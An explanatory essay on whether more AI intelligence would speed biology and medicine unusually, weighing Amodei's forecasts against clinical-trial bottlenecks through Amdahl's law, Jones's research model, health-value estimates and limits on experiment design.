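# Whether returns to intelligence are unusually high in biology and medicine

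## How a medicine is found and tested, and what is claimed for AI

Returns to intelligence are the extra progress a field makes when the thinking applied to it becomes better, faster or more plentiful, while its other inputs (money, laboratories, patients, time) stay fixed. The idea matters in medicine because some people who build AI systems expect them to bring decades of medical progress in a few years. They reason, roughly, that living things are too complicated for human minds, so better minds would get much further. Many drug developers reply that their progress is not limited by a lack of intelligence.

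People often merge the claims that progress in medicine is very valuable, that more intelligence would speed it up a great deal, and that it would speed up medicine more than other fields. Nearly everyone accepts the first, but the other two are separate questions. AI could double the pace of medicine and still speed up mathematics or software far more, because work in those fields doesn't have to wait for patients to recover.

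### From a target to an approved drug

A hypothetical drug for a chronic inflammatory disease starts as a guess about a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug will act on. Researchers notice that patients have too much of a signalling protein and suppose that blocking it would ease the disease. But the protein could be a harmless by-product of the disease, and the researchers may not find that out for years.

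Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the protein. They screen and modify molecules until a few bind tightly, last long enough in the body and have little effect on other proteins, then choose the best as the candidate. Much of this work now happens on computers. According to MedCity News, Chris Boerner, chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, said at an Anthropic launch event in 2026 that his company uses AI to screen all its small-molecule candidates before any reaches a wet lab, where people handle physical samples. Researchers then use preclinical models (cell cultures, animals and computer simulations) to try to predict what the candidate will do in people.

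Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small group. Phase II tests for the first evidence of benefit in patients, and phase III tests whether that benefit holds on a large scale. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then reviews the results and decides whether to approve the medicine.

Most candidates fail before approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease. A programme entering phase I had only a 6.7 per cent chance of approval. The table shows these success rates alongside lengths and costs for drugs against common diseases, which come from *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* (2019). The costs are in 2013 dollars and include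 the return investors forgo while they wait. Each phase's cost is weighted by the chance that a candidate reaches that phase. The review length is for the FDA and comes from a policy paper by OpenAI.

| Stage | Purpose | Length | Expected cost per candidate | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 1.7 years | $4.6 million | 47.3% | 473 |
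| Phase II | First evidence of benefit | 2.3 years | $10.0 million | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Large-scale confirmation | 2.1 years | $28.5 million | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | 0.8 years | – | 91.8% | 67 |

Phase III takes about two thirds of expected spending, even though most candidates never reach it. Phase II eliminates the largest share of candidates. The chance of approval varies widely by disease, and Chancellor puts it at 19.1 per cent for blood diseases and 4.7 per cent for cancer. An analysis published in 2014 found 10.4 per cent overall, so the odds have worsened since then, though part of the drop is deliberate because companies now look for signs of benefit as early as phase I and abandon weak candidates sooner.

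The three phases in the table add up to about six years, but the real wait is longer because there are gaps between trials. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives a median of ten years for all of clinical development in 2025, including those gaps. That was up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to an IQVIA executive writing in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and over the same year the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. Other estimates of human testing run from seven years upwards, depending on which drugs and gaps they include. OpenAI gives 12 to 15 years for the full path from research to approval, of which 8.3 are clinical development. That leaves roughly four to seven years for everything else, most of it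 before the first human dose.

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. This figure covers the 20 companies that spend the most on research and includes what they spent on drugs that failed, so it is much higher than the cost of any single set of trials. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) attributes about 77 per cent of the clinical failures for which companies reported a reason to biological factors. Better thinking might prevent such failures, because they stem from a poor understanding of the biology.

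### The compressed 21st century

The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and worked in biology before AI. He predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, and calls the result the "compressed 21st century". *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026) lists what Amodei thinks this could include: prevention of nearly all infectious disease, large falls in cancer deaths, effective treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and much longer healthy lives.

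The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, and Amodei means something specific by the term. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition in full:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, biology included.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video and the internet, and so can order materials, give people instructions and direct experiments.
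- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- It runs in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world.
- The copies can pursue separate tasks or collaborate, as people do.

Biologists often object that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments through robots or human assistants. His central estimate, based on how past breakthroughs came about, is that such a system would make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He doesn't think it could fit a century of progress into a year, because experiments take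 time and researchers have to repeat them. He names data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things as the main limits. He expects clinical trials to go much faster for drugs that work very well.

*一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a small existing example of the idea: Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company with one full-time employee. Its founder used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from idea to promising mouse experiments in under 18 months. A person was still in charge, so this falls well short of a virtual biologist, but Claude did more than analyse data.

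Amodei's 2026 essays make the same scientific claim as before but put more weight on institutions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) predicts many more drug candidates, with larger effects and better safety, including some for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. It also notes that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload this system". In 2024 Amodei treated a timeline of about one year per drug as compatible with his forecast, but on his 2026 account the benefits to patients depend on governments changing the rules.

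By contrast, in November 2026 Anthropic released a video for prospective investors in which Amodei forecast that AI would deal with cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness in less than ten years. Outlets differ on how strongly he put it. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) uses "eliminate" in its headline, while EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that the four would no longer be major unsolved problems for medicine. EconoTimes also notes that the 2024 essay made its timeline conditional on powerful AI. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, which narrows the gap between the essay and the video. They are still different forecasts, because someone who doubts that powerful AI is close can accept the essay and reject the video.

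### The case that human testing is the constraint

The strongest opposing view is that AI will design better drugs but will not bring many more medicines to patients soon. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and co-founded a project to make clinical trials more abundant, writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that the main barriers to progress today are "rarely a lack of intelligence". She compares medicine with housing in London, where builders have long known how to put up houses but planning rules stop them. However good a drug candidate is, researchers still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see what happens. AI cannot easily replace this stage with reasoning, because the data it would need to predict a drug's effects in people come mostly from trials in people.

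The second half of the argument is that drug companies already have plenty of candidates. Citeline (2026), which tracks the industry, counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide early in 2026. By contrast, companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). According to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising academic candidate to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to pursue. Liu's firm builds AI systems for running trials, so he gains if people believe that trials are the problem. Santoro (2026) likewise argues that finding molecules "was never the costly, failure-prone part" of making a medicine.

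These figures do not show that good drugs are plentiful. There are 22,940 candidates, but on Chancellor's numbers about 93 per cent of those entering trials will fail, and the company that turned Liu away could not have known which of its "good drugs" would work. Reliable candidates may still be scarce, and Amodei is promising better candidates as well as more of them. The argument about waiting is stronger, since even a drug that is certain to work has to be tested.

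### How far apart the forecasts are

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, takes a position between these. He estimates that AI tools could cut the time to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate from around 8 to 16 per cent, MedCity News reported. He sits on Anthropic's board and was speaking at the launch of an Anthropic product. Narasimhan divides the delay into three parts: finding information, organising the work, and waiting for biological processes. He expects AI to remove nearly all of the first and much of the second. He said "the biological latency we're stuck with", and puts it at about 60 per cent of the total.

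Sixty per cent of 12 years is 7.2 years, so the lower end of his forecast already assumes that almost every delay other than biology disappears. Even this near-best case is far from a tenfold speed-up. Doubling the success rate yields twice as many medicines from the same candidates. Shortening the path brings each medicine forward by four or five years, but the number arriving each year stays the same afterwards unless companies use the savings to run more trials. To produce ten times as many new medicines a year, they would also have to test five times as many candidates. Amodei could fairly answer that he is counting progress, not approvals, and that one cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth more than a dozen cancer drugs that each add a few months of life.

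Other executives promise less. Boerner's company, a Claude customer, aims to cut development times by 30 per cent and expects to beat that target, but he warned against talk of "curing cancer in our lifetime". Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, and describes AI as "creeping into everything", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026). Deloitte finds that AI has not yet cut the time or cost of development at scale. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026), who edits a trade publication, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much of biology remains unknown.

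*MIT Technology Review* called Amodei's ten-year forecast impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. It is not strictly impossible, since seven years of testing would leave almost three to find the drug, and some of the drugs that matter may already be in trials. But the forecast leaves very little room for delay. Anthropic, which counts nine of the ten largest drug companies as customers, bought Mithril in 2026 and now develops drugs itself. Liu reports that the first of these could enter human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Seven years of testing would then end in late 2035, about a year before the deadline Amodei gave investors. Testing that took ten years, the median for 2025, would end in late 2038.

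## What "returns to intelligence" means and how they can be measured

Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from a disagreement about what would still hold medicine back once good thinking was plentiful. Amodei approaches this question using the economic concept of marginal return, which is the extra output gained by adding a little more of one input, such as labour, land or capital, while the others stay the same. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. He proposes asking similarly how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

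By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. His guess is that five things limit what more of it can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the result of the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better.
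- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can hold up technologies that work, and Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

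Amodei considers speed, data and complexity the main obstacles in biology, and the three are connected. So many processes interact in a living body that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one, which leaves the data noisy even when plentiful. When he measured proteins in his own research, the results often didn't show which cells, or which part of the cell, a protein came from. Human constraints become important later, during clinical trials.

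He also expects some of these limits to loosen with time. Scientists who now need live animals for an experiment might learn the same thing from cells in a dish if someone clever enough invented the method. So AI would run into obstacles everywhere at first and gradually find ways around many of them. This matters for the definition because returns to intelligence are measured with other inputs held fixed. Sceptics who point to today's laboratories and trial rules can be right about the short run even if optimists, who often count on AI to change both, are right about the long run.

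### Better, faster or more numerous

Amodei's powerful AI is better than a human scientist, faster, and available in millions of copies. These advantages don't all help with the same problems. A hypothetical team testing a treatment in mice might need eight rounds of experiments, each taking six months plus a month of planning and analysis, for a total of 56 months. Thinking ten times as fast would save only about seven months, because the experiments would take as long as before. Extra thinkers could run other projects in parallel, given enough mice and cages, but wouldn't shorten this one. A better thinker who learned as much from four rounds as others do from eight would finish in 28 months.

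Some people doubt that thinking can get much better than it is. The economist Noah Smith collected several versions of this view in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, thinks intelligence has an upper bound because it measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares getting smarter to making a ball rounder, and thinks the ball is already fairly round. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real tasks, such as forecasting elections, depend so much on chance that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

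Even if they are right, speed and numbers could still bring large gains. Smith points out that people can build more data centres whenever they choose, whereas nobody knows how to raise the number of human minds by much. But a million extra minds won't help a field held up by the time mouse experiments take. In such a field, the gain has to come from needing fewer experiments.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It is called Amdahl's law, and it works for any process made of steps that follow one another:

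S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. The unimproved part, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

For example, Narasimhan's path to approval takes 12 years, of which 60 per cent is spent waiting for biological processes and 40 per cent is work that AI could speed up (p = 0.4). If AI doubles the speed of that work, the whole path becomes 1.25 times as fast and takes 9.6 years. A tenfold speedup shortens it to 7.7 years, and an infinite one to 7.2. Most of the time saved comes from the early speedups, and making AI more intelligent after that saves little more.

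To make the whole path ten times as fast, the part that AI can't shorten would have to fit into 1.2 years instead of 7.2. Amodei's best reply is that the 60 per cent could fall. Trials are long partly because most drugs have small effects, which take many patients and a lot of time to detect, so better drugs would shorten the trials. If he is right, p is larger than it looks. Amdahl's law takes p as given, so it can't settle the argument, but the maximum speedup depends heavily on p.

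### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law deals with a single project and leaves out money. A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another, and the economist Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include all research equipment from microscopes to AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it yields more per dollar than a person would. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the less productive tasks limit overall progress.

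Jones represents the last of these with a number called θ (theta). If r(j) is the output of task j, the rate of progress is proportional to

(∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

This is an average of the outputs of all the tasks, and θ determines what kind of average it is. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, where high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, and at minus infinity only the weakest matters. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic average. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average goes to infinity, but the harmonic average rises only to 2.

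The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks to make as much progress as possible. For small improvements, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals the share of the budget spent on machines. Wages are about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones takes the machine share to be one third. Machines that are 1 per cent better would then give about 0.33 per cent more progress.

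That elasticity falls as machines improve, because the tasks they perform matter less and less compared with everything else. In Jones's formula, machines ten times as good make progress 1.68 times as fast, machines a hundred times as good make it 2.04 times as fast, and infinitely good machines make it 2.25 times as fast.

### Where the limits come from

To derive the limits at θ = −1, let u be the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI does not improve, and suppose AI does everything else perfectly and at no cost.

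With a harmonic average, each task slows progress in proportion to 1/r(j), much as each step in Amdahl's law adds to the total time. When the laboratory divides its budget optimally, a task's share of this slowing equals its share of spending. If the improved tasks no longer slow progress, only the unimproved tasks' share, u, remains, and progress becomes 1/u times as fast, as in Amdahl's law but with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

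But the laboratory also has money left over. It used to spend a fraction u of its budget on the remaining tasks and can now spend the whole budget on them, which buys 1/u times as much of each. Progress therefore speeds up by a further factor of 1/u, for a total of 1/u².

If AI perfects all the tasks that machines do now, only people's wages remain, so u is two thirds and the gain is (3/2)², or 2.25. Jones points out that much of the machine third is buildings, materials and laboratory equipment that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, u rises to five sixths and the gain shrinks to 1.44. If AI perfects all the machine tasks and takes over a quarter of the human ones, u is one half. The table compares the results with and without moving the money.

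| What AI does perfectly and at no cost | Share of old budget on everything else (u) | Gain if money stays where it was (1/u) | Gain if freed money moves (1/u²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks, 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half of machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 | 18 |
| All machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

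Jones gives four of the figures in the last column. The 18 comes from applying the same formula to a case he doesn't work out, and it shows how sensitive the 225 is to its assumptions. The gain reaches 225 only if microscopes, buildings and chemicals also become free. If half of that spending remains, more than nine tenths of the gain disappears.

The table also shows that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In Jones's model, AI, however clever it is, can't bring the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects until it takes over about half of the tasks that people now do. At 60 per cent, machines need to become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed-up, and at 80 per cent about ten times is enough. Jones concludes that even millions of cheap geniuses wouldn't bring a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

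Amodei's virtual biologist gets around this by directing robots and human assistants. In the model, robots would count as automation but human assistants would not, because they still have to be paid and can only work so fast. So the two men disagree mainly about how much hands-on work robots will take over, which is measurable.

Jones suggests estimating θ by breaking research down into small tasks, as a benchmark called PaperBench does for machine learning. It divides the work of reproducing 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI of early 2025 scored 21 per cent, and AI has improved a great deal since. Researchers could break down other fields in the same way, compare what AI and people cost for each task, and vary the inputs. Jones has not made these measurements for drug development, but he reasonably expects AI to speed it up only modestly, because experiments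 make up so much of the work.

### When money cannot be moved

Whether 1/u or 1/u² is the better guide for medicine depends on the question. A patient wants to know how soon a particular drug will arrive. Money saved elsewhere can't shorten a five-year follow-up, so Amdahl's law (1/u) is the better guide. A government might care more about how many new medicines arrive each year. Savings can pay for more trials in parallel, so Jones's larger figure (1/u²) could apply.

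But they apply only if there are more trials to buy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that as scientific ideas become almost free, the cost of testing them physically will stay high unless someone invests heavily in laboratories and other infrastructure. Clinical trials also need volunteers, who are in limited supply. AI could make this worse, because if it gets better at tailoring treatments to particular kinds of patient, each trial will have to recruit from a smaller group.

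Jones assumes that prices stay the same, which is fair for one laboratory but less so for the whole drug industry. If AI saved every company money on chemistry, and they all tried to spend it on the same hospitals and patients, trials would become more expensive and part of the gain would be lost.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, consider the extreme case, in which the physical inputs don't grow at all. Their model, published by the Brookings Institution, covers the whole economy and divides production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I. Output is

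Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ does the same job as Jones's θ. When ρ is negative, each part needs the other, and output levels off however much intelligence is added. They call this "intelligence saturation". An excavator with a perfect driver still moves only as much earth as its shovel can hold. In health care, AI can improve diagnosis and paperwork, but staff can still treat only so many patients safely.

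The height of the plateau depends on ρ and on the physical part's initial share of the value of output. Kording and Marinescu set ρ at about −0.67. With that value, unlimited intelligence raises output to about 2.8 times its starting level if the physical share is 50 per cent, and about 1.7 times if it is 70 per cent. But nobody has measured ρ for intelligence and physical work. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their value from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, so the plateau follows from their assumptions, and its height is a guess.

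The evidence Kording and Marinescu offer for saturation is suggestive at best. Computers became vastly cheaper during the 1990s and 2000s, yet computing never added more than one percentage point a year to economic growth. In 2024, American workers reported that AI had saved them about 1.4 per cent of their time, averaged over users and non-users. Bottlenecks would explain both findings, but so would slow adoption, and the chatbots of 2024 were far weaker than the agents of 2026. They also cite a study of gifted children that excluded two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low, but this may be evidence about IQ tests more than about intelligence.

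### How firm Jones's numbers are

Jones takes θ = −1 from a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. For each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, they estimated the value of θ that best fit how results changed with the inputs. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. The inputs in that study were people, however. Jones assumes that machines and people limit each other in the same way that colleagues do, which is plausible but untested for AI.

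The larger results depend heavily on θ. With θ = −0.5, the limit of 225 becomes 3,375, and with θ = −2 it drops to 58. The 2.25 figure changes much less, to 3.4 or 1.8. The model therefore gives fairly solid support to the claim that perfecting what machines already do would bring a modest gain, but very little to any particular figure for what happens when AI does nearly everything.

Jones also suggests a rough check that needs no statistics, which is to take an important research task that has already become vastly easier and see whether the field then advanced much faster. Economists rely on calculations that would take a lifetime by hand and take a computer about a minute, but their understanding of the economy hasn't improved in proportion. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made an important task in drug design enormously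 easier, but in his view it has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

A more basic weakness is that Jones treats the list of tasks as fixed. New methods can remove a task, which has the same effect in the model as doing it at no cost, because u falls. For example, AI could ease the bottleneck of a long animal study by finding a quick test in cells that makes the study unnecessary. This is Amodei's argument about the long run, and if it is right, 2.25 and even 225 are limits only on today's way of doing research.

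Tasks may not disappear quickly. Researchers have to show that a quick test gives the same answers as a slow one before they can drop the slow one, which usually means running it at least once more. Tomašev and colleagues describe simulations as often crude approximations that are useful for filtering ideas but can't replace experiments. New tools also create new work. Computing transformed particle physics, but people still do a large share of the field's important research tasks.

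The model also treats each task's productivity as separate from the others, which is a problem in medicine because a company that chooses a better target gets more out of every trial that follows. Intelligence can therefore relieve a bottleneck such as trials without making them faster, by reducing the number of drugs entering them that are bound to fail.

However, all these figures apply to the moment when AI improves, before its discoveries have affected the field. If each advance leaves harder problems behind, as the long fall in research productivity suggests, the initial burst of progress will fade.

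### Compared with mathematics and software

Mathematics is the obvious comparison for biology and medicine, and AI has done extremely well at it. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, an AI model in 2026 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by another such set. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. AI also settled an important question in quantum cryptography, and the best models can now solve many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős fairly easily.

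A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general mathematical claim, and others can check it by calculation, without growing cells or enrolling patients. A programmer can likewise run new code and see within minutes whether it passes its tests, though finding out whether people want to use it takes longer. When checking is quick, an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

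The mathematical results also count against Chollet's view, at least in mathematics. Human mathematicians did not settle the Jacobian conjecture in 87 years, even with computers and each other's help. The problem evidently needed better, faster or more thinking, though the result alone doesn't show which of these made the difference.

Amdahl's law illustrates how much fields could differ. If AI could do all but a twentieth of the work in some branch of mathematics, the limit on the speed-up would be 20 times. On Narasimhan's figures, the limit for getting a drug approved is 1.67 times. The twentieth is invented, but it would have to be far too low for medicine to have the higher limit.

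People who expect enormous effects from AI agree about this ordering. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, but they expect progress to be fastest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. Jones also groups drug development with particle physics, and Tomašev and colleagues predict that fields whose results a computer can check will progress faster than others.

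Computational biology is on the fast side of that divide, so returns to intelligence vary within biology. Working out a protein's shape from its sequence is largely a computing problem, but finding out whether blocking that protein helps patients is not. Much laboratory work falls in between. It is slower than mathematics but may well respond to AI more than particle physics does, because biologists can run thousands of cheap experiments on cells at once, while physicists share a few accelerators.

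Returns to intelligence are probably lower in medicine as a whole than in mathematics or software, which is consistent with Amodei's essay. He claims that returns are high for a small number of major discoveries in biology. He also makes a claim about value, that biology is probably where scientific progress could most directly improve people's lives.

### What a speed-up is worth

An elasticity measures how much faster a field moves, but not whether anyone benefits. To put a value on better health, economists ask how much people would pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. In an influential 2006 paper, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used this approach to value the improvements in American health over the 20th century,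 and found them equivalent to around 40 per cent of GDP per person. That figure comes from *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* (Ashwin, Ellison and Scott, 2025), which updates the estimates.

In later work along the same lines, *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit at about 4 to 5 per cent of GDP a year for each year of life expectancy gained. With American output at roughly $65,000 a person, that is about $2,600 to $3,300 per person a year. These figures are for slower ageing, which makes people healthier as well as longer-lived, so a drug that added a year of severe illness would be worth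 much less.

With numbers of this size, a small speed-up in medicine can be worth more than a large one elsewhere. Suppose AI makes medical progress 1.5 times as fast and progress in another field ten times as fast. Each year, medicine gains an extra half-year of normal progress and the other field gains an extra nine years. The medical gain is worth more if a normal year of medical progress is worth over 18 times as much as a normal year in the other field. That is easy to believe when the other field is a branch of pure mathematics whose results have no immediate use.

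It is harder to believe that returns are higher in medicine than in software. American life expectancy rose by two and a half years between 2000 and 2023, or about 0.11 years annually. If each extra year of life expectancy is worth 4 to 5 per cent of GDP, the average annual gain was worth about half a per cent of GDP. At its peak, computing added up to twice that each year. A tenfold speed-up in software could therefore be worth far more than a 1.5-fold speed-up in medicine, and some of its value would also show up in medicine.

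Even half a per cent is generous, because not all of the extra years were healthy. Ashwin and colleagues cite an estimate that healthy life expectancy in the United States fell by 1.4 years over the same period. They find that the value of Americans' health has been declining since 2010, while health spending has risen from 13.3 to 17.8 per cent of GDP so far this century. These declines happened while medical research continued, so faster research would not guarantee better health.

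The value of a medical advance also depends on what else can be cured. Jones notes that people rely on many organs and can die if any one fails, so curing heart disease alone would leave many patients to die of cancer or dementia a few years later. Ashwin and colleagues estimate that each further reduction in the diseases of old age is worth more than the one before, because more people survive to benefit from it and are healthy enough to enjoy the extra years. If AI speeds up work on only one of these diseases, the benefit will be much smaller than the estimated trillions, because most of that value comes from making progress on all of them together.

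## Whether high-dimensional problems reward more intelligence

Returns to intelligence look lower in medicine than in mathematics because cells and patients take time. The optimists' argument from complexity pulls the other way. Biological problems are high-dimensional, meaning that their outcomes depend on very many variables, often interacting. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Thousands of interacting variables determine whether someone falls ill and whether a drug helps.
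2. A human mind can't keep thousands of variables in view at once.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could.
4. More intelligence would therefore bring unusually large gains in biology.

Thousands of variables clearly matter in biology. Even a single drug often acts on several targets, although drugs are usually described as acting on one. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who studies why drug research became less productive and now runs a biotechnology company, said that many psychiatric drugs are "magic shotguns" that bind to many receptors. When he last looked, nobody had found a simple link between a drug's binding pattern and its effects on people.

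The limits of the human mind matter less than they seem to, because biologists stopped relying on their minds alone decades ago, and an ordinary computer can fit an equation with 20,000 variables. An experiment can also capture the effects of variables that nobody understands. Scannell's example is James Black, who developed beta blockers in the 1960s by testing compounds on animal tissue (a piece of beating guinea pig heart, as Scannell recalls it). The tissue's response reflected all of a compound's effects together, so Black could improve his compounds without knowing what the receptor was made of.

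The bigger problem is that a mind that can hold 20,000 variables in view still needs data to find out how they affect each other, so the argument only works if the data already exist or are easy to get. Amodei, who counts complexity among the obstacles, doesn't rely on this argument. He is optimistic because he expects new methods to get around complexity.

Problems outside biology can be high-dimensional too. A proof with 50 steps and ten options at each step is one of 10^50 possible sequences, yet AI does very well at proofs. So high dimensionality alone can't show that returns to intelligence are higher in biology than elsewhere.

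### How many experiments a clever design saves

People have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which can form about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, and measured about 1,000 cells for each, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. At that rate, testing every gene singly in one type of cell would take 20 million cells, which large laboratories can manage. Testing every pair would take 200 billion cells, and testing every triple would take 1.3 quadrillion, which is impractical.

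But a researcher doesn't have to test every combination. Suppose ten of the 20,000 genes matter for some process, and switching off any one of them causes a visible change. Testing genes one at a time takes up to 20,000 experiments. A cleverer researcher switches off half the genes together. If something changes, that half contains at least one of the ten; otherwise, all ten are in the other half. Repeated halving finds one gene in at most 15 experiments, and repeating the search on the remaining genes finds all ten in at most 150. Blood banks pool donations for much the same reason, since one negative result clears many donors.

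There is little left to gain beyond this trick. A yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possibilities, and there are about 2.8 × 10^36 ways to pick ten genes from 20,000. Narrowing these down to one takes 122 halvings. An infinitely clever designer would therefore save at most 28 experiments compared with someone who keeps halving.

The gain from clever design also depends on how many genes matter and how noisy the results are. The table gives the smallest number of yes-or-no experiments that could reliably identify those genes out of 20,000. The figures for noisy results are approximate and come from a standard formula in information theory for how much information an unreliable answer provides.

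| Genes that matter | All results correct | 10% of results wrong | 40% of results wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 230 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 904 | 1,700 | 31,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,700 | 10,800 | 197,000 |
| 10,000 | 19,993 | 37,700 | 688,000 |

If half of the genes matter, the best possible design saves only seven of the 20,000 experiments needed to test them one at a time. Noise is almost as great an obstacle, since finding just ten genes takes thousands of experiments when 40 per cent of results are wrong. Good design still helps, because someone testing genes one at a time would also have to repeat each test, but it can't bring the number back down to the 122 needed without noise.

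This search is harder in real cells. A cell with half its genes switched off dies. If it could tolerate having 20 genes switched off at a time, the first round would take 1,000 experiments, and finding the ten genes inside their pools would take up to 50 more. Effects can also cancel, as when one gene in the pool raises inflammation and another lowers it. Some genes back each other up, so an effect appears only when both are off. If the researcher splits such a pair between two pools, neither pool shows the effect.

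The sparsity of real biology therefore matters a great deal. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) analysed an experiment in which other researchers had increased the activity of 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. For each pair, they checked the activity of 1,000 genes and looked for cases where the combined effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. They found 5,035 such interactions out of a possible 124,000, or about 4 per cent.

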